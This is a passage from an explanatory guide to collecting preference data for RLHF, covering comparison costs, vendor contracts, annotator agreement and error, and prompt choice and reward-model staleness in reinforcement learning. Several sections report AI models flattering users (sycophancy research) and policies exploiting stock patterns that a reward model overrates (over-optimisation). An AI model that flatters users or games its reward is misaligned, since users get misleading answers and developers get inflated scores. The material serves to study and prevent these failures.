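so the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 bought about 3.3 points in all. The first cost 8,000 comparisons. A fourth would cost another 64,000 for the same 1.1 points, eight times the price. A larger reward model would have been the better purchase at that stage, and it needs no new annotation at all. The particular numbers belong to old models and one task, but the shape is common enough that a team should expect it: steady gains per doubling mean shrinking gains per dollar.

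Gains this small can easily be noise. If a reward model's accuracy is near 70%, a test on 1,000 independent pairs has a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way, which is larger than a 1.1-point improvement. With 10,000 pairs, the margin is about 0.9 points. Scoring both reward models on the same pairs helps distinguish a real gain from noise, as does repeating each run with several random seeds. Pairs from one ranking do not count as independent here either.

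In the following invented case, a company has 16,000 comparisons across four kinds of work and trains its reward model three times, on a quarter, half and all of them. It tests on 2,000 separate prompts of each kind, so differences under about two points mean little. The last column shows how often two annotators make the same choice, a rough guide to how predictable the choices are.

| Kind of work | Quarter | Half | All | Annotator agreement |
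|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 69% | 72% | 73% | 74% |
| Summarising contracts | 61% | 65% | 69% | 80% |
| Advice on tone | 55% | 56% | 56% | 57% |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 60% | 61% | 61% | 88% |

Only the contracts row clearly justifies buying more comparisons. Its curve is still rising by four points each time the number of comparisons doubles, and it has room to rise further. For emails, the reward model already predicts an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would, so the money is better spent elsewhere.

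The other two curves are flat for different reasons. On tone, annotators agree barely more often than chance, so another 10,000 of their choices would mostly add noise. The company should first decide what it means by good tone and rewrite its instructions. On spreadsheet formulas, annotators agree with each other, but the reward model still can't match their judgments. It may be too small, or it may be unable to tell whether a formula works just from reading it. Running the formulas would show whether they work, without any annotators.

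As with demonstrations, the curve doesn't measure accuracy on new kinds of prompt or on answers from a policy that has since changed. Reward model accuracy is also only a means to a better assistant, so before signing a second contract, the company should train the assistant against both the half-data and full-data reward models and have people compare the results.

### Twelve million pairs that added nothing

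A flat curve can also mean that the labels are bad. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from public collections, many of them labelled by language models. In an experiment on an early version of the set, they added 12 million of these pairs without checking them, and the reward model did not improve. When they added checked pairs instead, scores kept rising.

The team checked the pairs in two stages. First, people verified a small set under strict rules, and the team used this set to find the reward model's mistakes. For each verified pair, the software fetched similar unverified ones, up to eight if the reward model had picked the wrong answer and fewer if it had picked the right one with high confidence. Language models then labelled the fetched pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, which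 involved no people, the team used reward models trained in the first stage to screen the remaining millions. It kept pairs whose published label matched the reward models' choice and had language models relabel many of the others.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the early version beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, after only about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the set. The labels on some of the discarded pairs were wrong more often than right, and scores rose again when the team swapped winner and loser in those pairs and put them back in.

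Which part of the checking did the work? Over one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3. In a separate experiment the team varied what the annotators had in front of them:

| What the annotators used | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model, no new data | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
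| Also notes on the task and the qualities to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and other tools, under a full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three groups of annotators' pairs were different samples, and their results already differed by up to 0.6 points before any checking, so the 0.4 in the second row may come only from differences between the samples. The 3.2 is too large for that explanation. Giving annotators a way to look things up did more than asking them for a quick opinion, which is a reason to buy fewer comparisons and allow more time for each.

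A little evidence points the other way. Stiennon's team found that most of its attempts to filter data made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help. The source of the data may explain why Liu's team found otherwise. Stiennon's annotators had passed a trial, worked on a single task and got regular feedback, so there was little bad data to remove and every deletion lost useful information. Liu's team was filtering data that other people had collected. A team should examine a sample of its own comparisons before deciding which situation it is in.

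Wang and colleagues give a second reason to doubt that volume alone is enough. They compared two starting points for their 72-billion-parameter reward model: an ordinary chat model, and WorldPM, the same kind of model after further training on 15 million varied preference pairs. WorldPM was ahead early on, but by the end of training on the 82,000 pairs the ordinary model had passed it, 95.2 to 94.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. That lead is weak evidence that the ordinary model was better, since Liu and colleagues found that gains at the top of RewardBench often fail to appear on other tests. Still, the 15 million extra pairs left no visible advantage. Repeating the 82,000 pairs didn't help either, since a single pass gave the best result and longer training gave worse ones.

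### What a contract delivers

Human comparisons are slow to make. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of hours of annotator time. It contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries of a sentence or two, so even 2,000 hours would come to almost two minutes per comparison. Checking a long piece of code takes far longer.

Most teams hire a specialist company to do the work. Lambert says a typical smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, when the buyer reads the early batches and rewrites any instructions that proved ambiguous. Buyers can expect to throw out a larger share of these batches than of later ones. They hope to see the new data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week.

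Suppose such a contract delivers 5,000 comparisons a week, for a total of 30,000 at about $17 each. If the team discards 60% of the first two weeks' work and 10% of the rest, it keeps 22,000, at a cost of nearly $23 each. The invoice will still list 30,000, so the finance department's count and the count in the training logs can differ by a quarter even if nobody is hiding anything.

Even a team with enough money faces other constraints. Annotators for mathematics and code have to be booked weeks ahead, and a team that postpones collection until the next month may lose its place. Vendors favour large or famous customers. Lambert writes that some vendors have delivered what they promised only after threats of legal or financial action, and that the standard terms often forbid buyers to publish the data. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference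 data along with their collection methods.

From the first day, the buyer also needs a working pipeline that can train on each batch and tests that can detect an improvement. A team doing this for the first time often lacks these. It reaches the last two weeks of the contract still unsure whether the early data helped. Because the contract is still running, it keeps paying for comparisons between answers from a model it does not trust. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons they never used to train a final model. A signed contract and a full delivery are therefore good evidence that a team bought human feedback, but rather weak evidence that it trained its assistant on that feedback.

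## How reliable do the judgements have to be?

Two careful people who read the same pair of answers often pick different ones. A team can still train a good reward model on such judgements if the mistakes are random and there are enough comparisons. If most annotators tend to make the same mistake, the reward model learns it, and more comparisons only reinforce it.

### Choosing and instructing annotators

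Ouyang and colleagues found InstructGPT's roughly 40 annotators through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Besides taking the writing and ranking tests, candidates flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as sexual, violent or political material. The researchers looked for candidates whose rankings and flags matched the researchers' own about 75% of the time. They also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech, because the law did not let the researchers hire by demographic group.

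Being a good judge therefore largely meant agreeing with a few OpenAI researchers. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it also determines whose preferences the model learns.

The written instructions define helpful, truthful and harmless answers and explain how to trade one quality against another. The evaluation rules usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but annotators should choose the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or loan applications. In borderline cases, they should ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

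The training rules put helpfulness first, so labellers could rank a useful answer with a false detail above a plainer, accurate one. The researchers knew that these rules differed from the ones used for evaluation. Putting safety first in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse, and they left that for later work. The detailed instructions in their appendix are the evaluation version, so a team that copies them is not using the rules behind InstructGPT's training data.

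During the project, the researchers answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room and changed rules that confused people. At first they asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but answering that required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected class.

More recent projects recruit specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of more than 6,400 annotators. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed to have worked as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair, and each wrote a sentence or two justifying their choice.

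### How often annotators agree

Two of the figures below come from the following papers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers compared their own choices with their crowdworkers'. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices the second time.

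| Who chose | Same choice |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training annotators, with each other (2022) | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| InstructGPT's held-out annotators, with each other (2022) | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| Stiennon's researchers, with each other (2020) | 73 ± 4% |
| Anthropic's researchers, with crowdworkers (2022) | About 63% |
| The same person, three days later (2026) | 68.0% |

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. InstructGPT's held-out annotators, who wrote none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other more often than the screened annotators did. The test did not visibly raise agreement, though it may have helped in other ways.

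Anthropic's researchers called their 63% agreement rate poor. They had guessed that people who write well also judge well, so they assessed their most prolific crowdworkers on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and did not filter anyone on agreement.

The 2026 participants judged answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and they still failed to repeat almost a third of their choices. They repeated 73.9% of those they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". With only 75 pairs, the overall figure could easily be off by ten points. Even so, some of the disagreement between two people may arise because neither would reliably repeat their own choices.

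Recent datasets often report Cohen's kappa instead, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If annotators choose each side about equally often, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, and InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Agreement can also be high when kappa is close to zero. Annotators who checked material for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when assistants should use remembered preferences, agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgements, with a kappa of −0.010. Nearly all the judgements fell in one category, so the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%.

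HelpSteer3's weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, is 0.890. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues calculated it after cleaning the labels. They kept the three judgements of each pair that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart on the scale from −3 to 3. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) went back to all the separate judgements behind the earlier HelpSteer2 and got 0.389. Cleaning doesn't explain the whole gap, since HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer on its own. The figure was 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Anyone buying data should ask for the agreement figure from before cleaning.

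HelpSteer3's ties also come from the cleaning, because annotators could not choose a tie. When two annotators find one answer slightly better and the third slightly prefers the other, the average rounds to 0, which counts as a tie.

### Why they disagree

When one person chooses A and another chooses B, the cause may be a careless click, vague instructions or a difference in taste. These need different remedies, but the record is the same in each case.

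Carelessness is the simplest cause of unreliable judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who gave the same answer, which merely repeated the prompt, 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. A team can give careless annotators feedback, slow the pace and replace anyone who does not improve. It can also tolerate a moderate amount of carelessness and buy more comparisons to compensate.

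Unclear instructions make careful people disagree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety as separate questions agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. With a single combined question, they agreed 61.65% of the time. The share of labels that passed inspection also fell, from at least 90% to below 80%. People differ on how much risk a useful answer is worth, and a combined question leaves each of them to decide.

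Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Asking the same annotator twice won't reveal these differences, because each annotator applies their own reading consistently. A team has to ask annotators to explain some of their choices, rewrite the instruction, and relabel the pairs that the old wording affected.

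Differences of taste are common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They then sorted samples of these pairs by apparent cause, allowing several causes for one pair:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
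| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

These figures probably understate carelessness. If an annotator misclicks on a pair with one long and one short answer, the result could easily be mistaken for a disagreement about length. To show that a disagreement is real, each annotator would have to judge the pair again and make the same choice.

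In PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to the annotator having no preference. One annotator had rated a routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to opinions formed on the spot, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view. These cases show that a rating doesn't always reflect an opinion, but the proportions don't apply to annotation in general, because the researchers picked the cases for their inconsistency.

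When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, another vote only shows which taste is more common among them. The team has to decide whom the assistant is for. It can write that decision as a rule, such as "under 150 words unless the user asks for more", or keep every annotator's choice and train a reward model that represents their disagreement.

An ordinary reward model is not good at telling pairs of answers that divide people from pairs they agree about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that theirs gave the favoured answer about as big a lead in score on both kinds of pair, even when they trained on every individual label. A reward model that predicted a spread of scores for each answer was better at telling them apart.

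### What random error costs

Suppose short answers are really better in 55% of pairs, and annotators flip a share e of their labels at random. The share of recorded wins for short answers is then

0.55 × (1 − e) + 0.45 × e

At e = 0.16 this comes to 53.4%. The lead over an even split has shrunk from 5 points to 3.4, or 5 × (1 − 2e). Flipping labels shrinks any lead by this factor, 1 − 2e, but leaves the chance variation in the count almost unchanged. For n labels that split nearly evenly, the margin of error is about 0.98/√n, so halving it takes four times the labels. To detect the smaller lead equally well, a team needs

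1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many labels as it would without errors. Bringing the margin of error down to the size of the lead takes about 384 error-free labels, 831 labels at e = 0.16 and 2,401 at e = 0.30. (If one side wins most of the time, errors cost even more.)

A team can estimate the error rate e from how often two annotators agree. If the annotators err independently and at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e².

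| Share of labels flipped | Two annotators agree | Labels needed, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 1.2 times |
| 0.16 | 73.1% | 2.2 times |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 4 times |
| 0.30 | 58.0% | 6.25 times |
| 0.40 | 52.0% | 25 times |

InstructGPT's annotators are close to the second row and Anthropic's early crowdworkers to the third. Moving from the third row to the second nearly halves the number of labels a team needs, so spending a few days on clearer instructions can help as much as doubling the dataset.

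The conversion is rough. It counts differences of taste as errors, which makes e look too high. Mistakes that annotators share make e look too low, because two people who make the same mistake agree.

If a team can afford three labels, should it spend them on one pair or on three? At e = 0.16, each label is worth (1 − 2e)² = 0.46 of an error-free label, so labels on three different pairs are worth 1.39 together. If three people judge one pair instead and the majority decides, the majority is wrong with probability

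3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 0.069

and its verdict is worth (1 − 2 × 0.069)² ≈ 0.74. No number of extra votes could raise this above 1, since a perfect verdict on one pair is still only one label. Three pairs also cover three prompts.

A team that never labels a pair twice can't estimate its annotators' error rate, e. A recorded win rate of 53.4% might mean a true rate of 53.4% with no errors, 55% at e = 0.16, or 58.5% at e = 0.30. If e is about 0.16, labelling 500 pairs twice, or 2.5% of a 20,000-pair set, measures agreement to within about four percentage points and puts e between roughly 0.13 and 0.19. It also makes sense to collect several labels for each pair in a test set, because disagreement between annotators limits the accuracy that any reward model can show on it.

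### Mistakes that annotators share

Adding more labels or annotators doesn't help when the errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring a confident false answer to a dull true one. A majority of five will then choose the false answer 68% of the time. If the reward model is trained on single labels instead, a hundred of them are some evidence that people prefer confident falsehoods, and ten thousand are overwhelming evidence.

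Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this kind of lean in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or assertive, and fitted a model that predicted people's choices from those features. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of an answer being chosen. But the effects were modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped.

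They also ran a direct test with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that argued persuasively for the misconception. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The beliefs at stake were the users' and not the workers' own, so the workers' mistakes probably didn't come from wanting their views confirmed. The workers had no internet access, and each false answer was the one a reward model rated most persuasive out of 4,096 attempts. An annotator who can look things up and reads ordinary answers should do better.

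A larger study found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with a claim the user had made. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

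| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference is harmless, since an assistant should agree with a user who is right. The bottom row is more worrying, and the datasets differ widely on it. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests, Chatbot Arena's voters were members of the public comparing models on a website, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of differing values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say annotators simply like agreement. Chatbot Arena's +23.4 is still a strong reason to check that kind of vote before training on it. Some of the categories may contain little more than a hundred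 pairs, so the −2.3 could be chance.

It is less clear how much of the flattery in finished models comes from these choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and often unable to separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

Inconsistent ratings can also be skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A team that treated those annotators' ratings as random noise and kept them would have ended up with a more permissive standard of harm. It is not yet known whether removing them produces a better reward model.

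### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The best-known estimate of chatbot use by crowdworkers is old and concerns writing. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and the style of the text that 33–46% of the Amazon Mechanical Turk workers hired to summarise abstracts had used a language model. Checking the style isn't possible when annotators only click A or B, because they write no text.

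Annotators who copy their verdicts from the same chatbot will mostly agree, even when it is wrong, so copying can make a dataset look better. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), where 468 crowdworkers rated assistants' answers, OpenAI's o3 model matched the average human score better than individual workers matched the average of the others (0.583 against 0.320 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa). A manager who checked only agreement would have mistaken copying from o3 for better work.

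Chatbots do worse at predicting what a particular person wants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model judge picked the answer the user preferred only 59.6% of the time. It also favoured answers that drew on the user's personal details substantially more often than users did.

HelpSteer3's annotators could search the web but not use language models, while Liu and colleagues let theirs consult leading chatbots. Liu and colleagues also used models to check pairs with objective answers in advance, though a person generally still read the answers. Help from a chatbot makes more sense for finding a wrong date than for deciding which of two poems is nicer. A team should write down its rule with the data, since otherwise nobody can tell later whose judgement the labels record.

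*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect copying from the choices alone. In an invented case, honest annotators choose A on 70% of all the pairs on which a popular chatbot chose A, and two honest annotators agree with each other on 70% of these pairs. One annotator's choice on one of these pairs matches the other's choice on a different one only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The extra 12 points of agreement on the same pair come from both people having read the same answers.

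An annotator who copies the chatbot chooses A every time. Their choices match an honest colleague's 70% of the time, whether you compare their answers on the same pair or on different pairs, so the extra agreement from judging the same pair is zero. It is also zero for someone who clicks at random.

The method worked well in simulations on two sets of subjective labels. It needs a good guess at which chatbot the annotators are using, and it can miss an annotator who reads the pair first and then mixes their own view with the chatbot's.

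### Checks to build in from the start

Hidden repeats are pairs of answers that an annotator judges again some days later, with their positions swapped. The swap reveals whether the annotator habitually picks the answer on the left.

Items with known answers are pairs where the team has already established which answer is better. Easy pairs catch only people who are not reading. A useful set also includes fluent answers with a factual error, prompts in which the user is confidently wrong, and pairs that current chatbots get wrong.

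In blind relabelling, a researcher or senior annotator judges a random sample without seeing the original choices. A reviewer who can see the original label may approve a choice they would not have made. Relabelling 400 pairs measures overall agreement to within about four percentage points.

The following results are invented, with about 100 pairs behind each figure:

| Annotator | Hidden repeats | Known answers | Known answers that chatbots get wrong | Blind relabelling |
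|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 4 | 61% | 72% | 68% | 59% |
| No. 9 | 92% | 94% | 90% | 57% |
| No. 15 | 96% | 95% | 22% | 70% |

Labeller 4 is careless, overworked or not skilled enough for the task, and the team should set aside their labels until it knows which. Labeller 9 reads closely and is consistent, but judges by a different standard from the person relabelling. The team should ask them to explain a dozen choices before treating the disagreements as errors, because the problem may be in the instructions. Labeller 15 is probably using a chatbot, because they do far worse than chance on the pairs that chatbots get wrong.

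Annotators' preference for flattery might not show up in any of the four columns if the person relabelling shares it. To detect it, the team should take the known-answer pairs in which the user is wrong and score all its annotators together on those pairs.

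## What does the reinforcement learning stage need if it uses no new labels?

The reinforcement learning stage needs suitable prompts and a reward model that still accurately scores the answers the policy currently produces. Inaccurate scores are easy to miss because the training loop runs just as smoothly with them.

### One training step

Suppose the software draws the prompt "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" The policy picks each token partly at random, so it can write four different answers. The reward model scores them 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 (invented numbers).

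A lone score has no meaning, so the software needs something to compare each score with. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses a separate value model, which predicts the score that the policy should expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the other answers to the same prompt. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained code-writing models with GRPO. For an answer with score r_i, the usual formula is:

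advantage = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.68, so the advantages are 1.5, 0.3, −0.6 and −1.2. The update makes the first answer much more probable, the second slightly more probable and the other two less probable. The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts. The software then discards the answers and moves on to other prompts.

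The reinforcement learning stage needs a lot of hardware. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) note in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that the training program typically holds three or four models in memory at once. Small rules matter too. For example, Huang and colleagues read the reward model's score at the token that ends the answer, and they don't use the score if that token is missing.

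### Prompts like the ones users send

Reinforcement learning trains the policy only on what the prompts ask for, so the prompts should resemble the requests the finished assistant will receive. InstructGPT's 31,144 prompts for this stage came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Ouyang and colleagues left out requests that customers' products sent through the API. People trying out a model may make different requests than finished products send, so even prompts from real customers can leave out some of the ways the model is used.

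The team removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that share a long opening passage. This catches repeated prompts from a customer who sends the same page of instructions a thousand times with a new product name at the end. It misses a request repeated in different words, and it can remove different questions about the same pasted document.

The team also allowed at most 200 prompts per user, so no user could supply more than about 0.6% of the 31,144 prompts. The prompts must therefore have come from at least 156 users. Without a cap, one customer who sent many requests for advertising copy could cause the model to train mostly on that task.

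As with the demonstrations, the team put all of each user's prompts in only one of the training, validation and test sets. It also filtered the training prompts for personal information.

This stage doesn't need prompts of its own, however. Huang and colleagues reused the Reddit posts from their 116,722 demonstrations, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took its prompts from a set of comparisons. A team with no separate prompt file for reinforcement learning may still have done this stage properly.

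### Prompts that teach nothing

Some prompts are realistic and still useless. Here are four invented cases under GRPO:

| Prompt | Scores of the four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Candle wax on a tablecloth | 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.5, 0.3, −0.6, −1.2 |
| "What is the capital of France?" | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| An olympiad problem, marked right (1) or wrong (0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
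| "Say hello in Spanish" | 1.51, 1.50, 1.50, 1.49 | 1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 |

In the second and third rows, every answer's score equals its group's mean, so the scores don't train the policy to favour one answer over another. This is true even though the answers in the second row are all good and those in the third are all bad. The team has generated and scored eight answers that provide no training signal.

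The result is worse in the last row, where the scores differ by a hundredth of a point, which is almost certainly noise. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation still produces advantages about as large as those in the first row, so the policy will learn to prefer one "Hola" to another for no reason.

PPO can still learn from four equal scores if they differ from the value model's prediction. If the value model predicted 1.0 and all four answers scored 1.5, all four become more probable, but the scores don't help the policy choose among them.

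With a pass-or-fail reward, one can work out how often this waste occurs. If the policy passes with probability p and writes G independent answers, the chance that they all get the same mark is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Policy's pass rate on the prompt | All 4 answers the same | All 16 answers the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | Under 0.01% |
| 80% or 20% | 41% | 3% |
| 95% or 5% | 81% | 44% |
| 99% or 1% | 96% | 85% |

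Prompts of medium difficulty are therefore the most useful, though sampling more answers can make some of the others useful too. Difficulty depends on the policy. It may pass a prompt half the time in the first week and 95% of the time by the third, so a team should measure pass rates again during a long run.

A learned reward model can also give equal scores to different answers because it doesn't detect the differences between them. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Razin and others that the result of training depends on both the reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary among answers to the same prompt.

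### Five million extra prompts

In the most direct experiment on choosing prompts, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance started with one million prompts and added five million more, mostly from open sources (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). A model of about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 on their tests with either the original million or all six million. In the larger run, scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then fell.

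Their main reward model compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. For about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's answer scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and contained stock patterns that the reward model scored highly. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

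So they kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of new prompts for each kind of task, and trained again on those and the original million. On a harder set of tests, a model of about 150 billion parameters improved from 34.0 to 35.1, even though the prompts had been selected using the smaller model. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave noticeably worse results.

A gain of 1.1 points is modest for a search through five million prompts. It also has two possible explanations, because a low score can mean either that the prompt is hard or that the reward model is hard to exploit on it. Shen and colleagues found some evidence for the second. Restoring the rejected maths and logic prompts helped slightly, which suggests that the harm came from the creative writing and role-play prompts, where the reward model had no known answer to check against. They also cite an earlier study of DPO in which overly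 difficult examples made training worse, so the gain is not a reason to pick the hardest prompts.

Experiments with code support the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 24,000 contest problems with verified tests, and separately on nearly twice as much synthetic data with automatically generated tests. The model averaged 37.0 on four coding benchmarks when trained on the contest problems, but 33.5 when trained on the synthetic data.

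CodeScaler then adds 20,000 problems that a language model wrote without tests, and scores the answers with reward models instead. With the paper's own reward model, also named CodeScaler, adding these problems raised the average from 38.6 to 39.6. With AceCodeRM, a ready-made reward model for code, the average fell from 33.2 to 32.4. The prompts were the same in both cases, so extra prompts help only if the reward model can judge the answers to them.

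### Why comparisons go stale

A reward model can be accurate when training starts and misleading a few thousand steps later, because the policy's answers change. Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 200 words and tended to prefer the more detailed one. The reward model learns to score detail highly, so reinforcement learning pushes the policy to write 300 words, then 600 with a heading over every paragraph. Annotators would find such an answer tiresome, but they were never shown one. The reward model therefore extends the trend it learned, and its scores keep rising as the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

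The comparisons are out of date because they cover answers that the policy no longer writes, though the labels may all be correct.

Huang and colleagues saw a sign of this in the Reddit summaries that Stiennon's team collected. The training comparisons covered 47 different pairings of answer sources, such as one version of a model against another, while the validation comparisons covered 241. Reward models were less accurate on the validation set, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar sources. But models usually do somewhat worse on unseen data anyway, so the drop alone doesn't show that the sources caused it.

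The remedy is to repeat the last two stages, starting with new comparisons between the newest policy's answers. Retraining the reward model on both the old and new comparisons is safer. If the newest policy no longer makes crude mistakes, the new pairs won't contain any, and a reward model trained only on those pairs could fail to penalize such mistakes.

InstructGPT's developers did only a little of this, and later teams repeated the cycle more often. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, cites Llama 2 and Anthropic's early work on Claude, whose developers both reported that several rounds of RLHF improved the final model. Llama 2's developers collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 stages, an average of about 100,000 per stage.

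### Must comparisons be on-policy?

On-policy comparisons are between answers from the model being trained or a recent version of it. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means the latest version, but Lambert says people who collect comparisons use it more loosely for the current family of models. He considers on-policy comparisons important for effective training but concedes that the need for them is "not well documented". The successful rounds at Anthropic and Meta are weak evidence of this need, because each round also added more data.

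For direct support he cites *RewardBench 2*, which he co-wrote. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO against 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine benchmarks. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1. The table leaves out three reward models that they made bad on purpose. Its last column gives results on a different group of benchmarks, where the reward models only picked the best of 16 answers from the policy before PPO.

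| Reward model built from | Comparisons used | Score after PPO | Score with best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (nine reward models) | Tülu's, with or without Skywork's | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B (two) | Skywork's only | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three) | Tülu's, with or without Skywork's | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The biggest drop is in the bottom row, which uses the same comparisons as the top row but a reward model built from a different model. Tülu and Llama Instruct even share a base model and differ only in their post-training. The drop persisted when the researchers loosened the KL penalty. Low accuracy doesn't explain it either, since the Llama-based reward models scored highest on the paper's own accuracy test.

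This is a useful warning against downloading the top reward model from a leaderboard and training against it, but it doesn't test whether it matters who wrote the compared answers. The middle row comes closer, because Skywork's comparisons lack Tülu's mixture of answers, which includes some from the policy itself. But the prompts also differ, and Malik and colleagues blame the prompts. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Reward models trained on Skywork's and Tülu's pairs together led to scores of 59.8 to 60.4, so adding Skywork's pairs did no visible harm.

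Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (October 2025), estimated how much training on a single comparison would lower a model's error on held-out comparisons. The useful comparisons differed from model to model, and a comparison that helped one model could harm another. Models of the same family had more useful comparisons in common than models of different families.

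They also made a comparison that bears more directly on the question. They trained models on UltraFeedback, a public set of answers from many models that GPT-4 had scored, using either all the training pairs or the 64% that their method picked for the model in question. A rival method had the model write its own answers and a reward model choose between them. These are average win rates against the SFT model over four sets of prompts, with a language model as judge:

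| Model | All pairs from other models | Selected pairs from other models | Pairs of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.8% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
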